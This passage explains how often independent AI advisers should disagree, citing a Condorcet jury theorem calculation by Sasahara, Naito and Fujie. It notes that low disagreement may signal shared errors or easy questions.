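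How often the advisers disagree is a partial test of whether they share errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that even ideal advisers should disagree often. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will dissent from the majority on 61 percent of questions, although the majority is almost always right. If a panel's members disagree much less often, they may share errors, or the questions may be easy. Sasahara and colleagues recommend ruling out easy questions before drawing conclusions, which again requires some questions with known answers.
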